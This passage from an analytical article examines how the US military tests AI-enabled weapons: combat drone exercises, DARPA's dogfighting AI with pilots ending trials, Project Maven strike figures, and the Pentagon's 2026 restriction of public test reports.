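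4. *An operational exercise.* The Air Force took the aircraft to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada for several days to try dispersed operations and a faster form of operational testing, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

Some of this resembles what the advisers wanted. The Air Force put the aircraft into realistic conditions while they were still prototypes. Its common standard should also make software easier to replace, and the Defense Science Board had recommended modular software in 2016. Modular software still has to be tested on each aircraft it will run on, however. Two aircraft and three software suppliers would make six combinations, and an update from one supplier would require new tests on both aircraft.

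The announcements give milestones but hardly any results. They don't report how often the software made a bad decision, how often a person had to take over, or what happened when the aircraft lost contact. A shot at a digital target can show that the aircraft releases the missile safely and at the right moment, but not that the missile would hit a real aircraft trying to escape. The Air Force is still working towards fielding, so testing after that point is not yet an issue.

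In an earlier research project, DARPA developed a dogfighting program that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. The agency then put it in a real aircraft with a test pilot who could switch it off. Josh Wallin of CNAS said in 2025 that the program's most exciting new manoeuvres often led pilots to end the test, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The pilots may have been right to stop, but each stop removed the evidence that testers most needed. Suppose the program does something strange in 30 of 100 fights, and the pilot stops it each time. It wins 56 of the other 70. Without the stops, it could have won anywhere from 56 to 86 fights, depending on whether the strange moves would have worked. Testers could narrow that range by replaying the 30 fights in a simulator, but only if the simulator is accurate for unusual manoeuvres, which is in doubt.

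Project Maven has been in service for years, so it should have the best record of testing after fielding. Its staff caught a bad update in 2019 or 2020. Stanley told Congress that Maven and the department's data platform had since helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a few weeks of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign in the Middle East. He considered it settled that the technology works. But the number of strikes only measures how much people used it. If one identification in a hundred were wrong, about 130 of those targets would be mistakes. Stanley did not give the actual error rate, though the testers may well know it.

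The programmes may have run the tests without publishing the results. The Pentagon has good reasons to hide the conditions in which a weapon fails, since an enemy could create them deliberately. But outsiders would also see no results if the tests had been poor, so they cannot grade either Maven or the combat aircraft at the third level. Members of Congress and auditors with security clearances are in a better position to do so.

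The public record has also shrunk. On 30 July 2026 the Director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) quotes the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". That danger is plausible, but the reports had been public for years, and foreign governments have presumably kept copies. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put its own copies online (POGO, 2026).

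The restriction will matter more for future reports. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a department-issued access card, despite a legal requirement to publish them. If that continues, almost everyone outside the government could be unable to read the Director's next assessments of AI-enabled weapons, even if they are unclassified.
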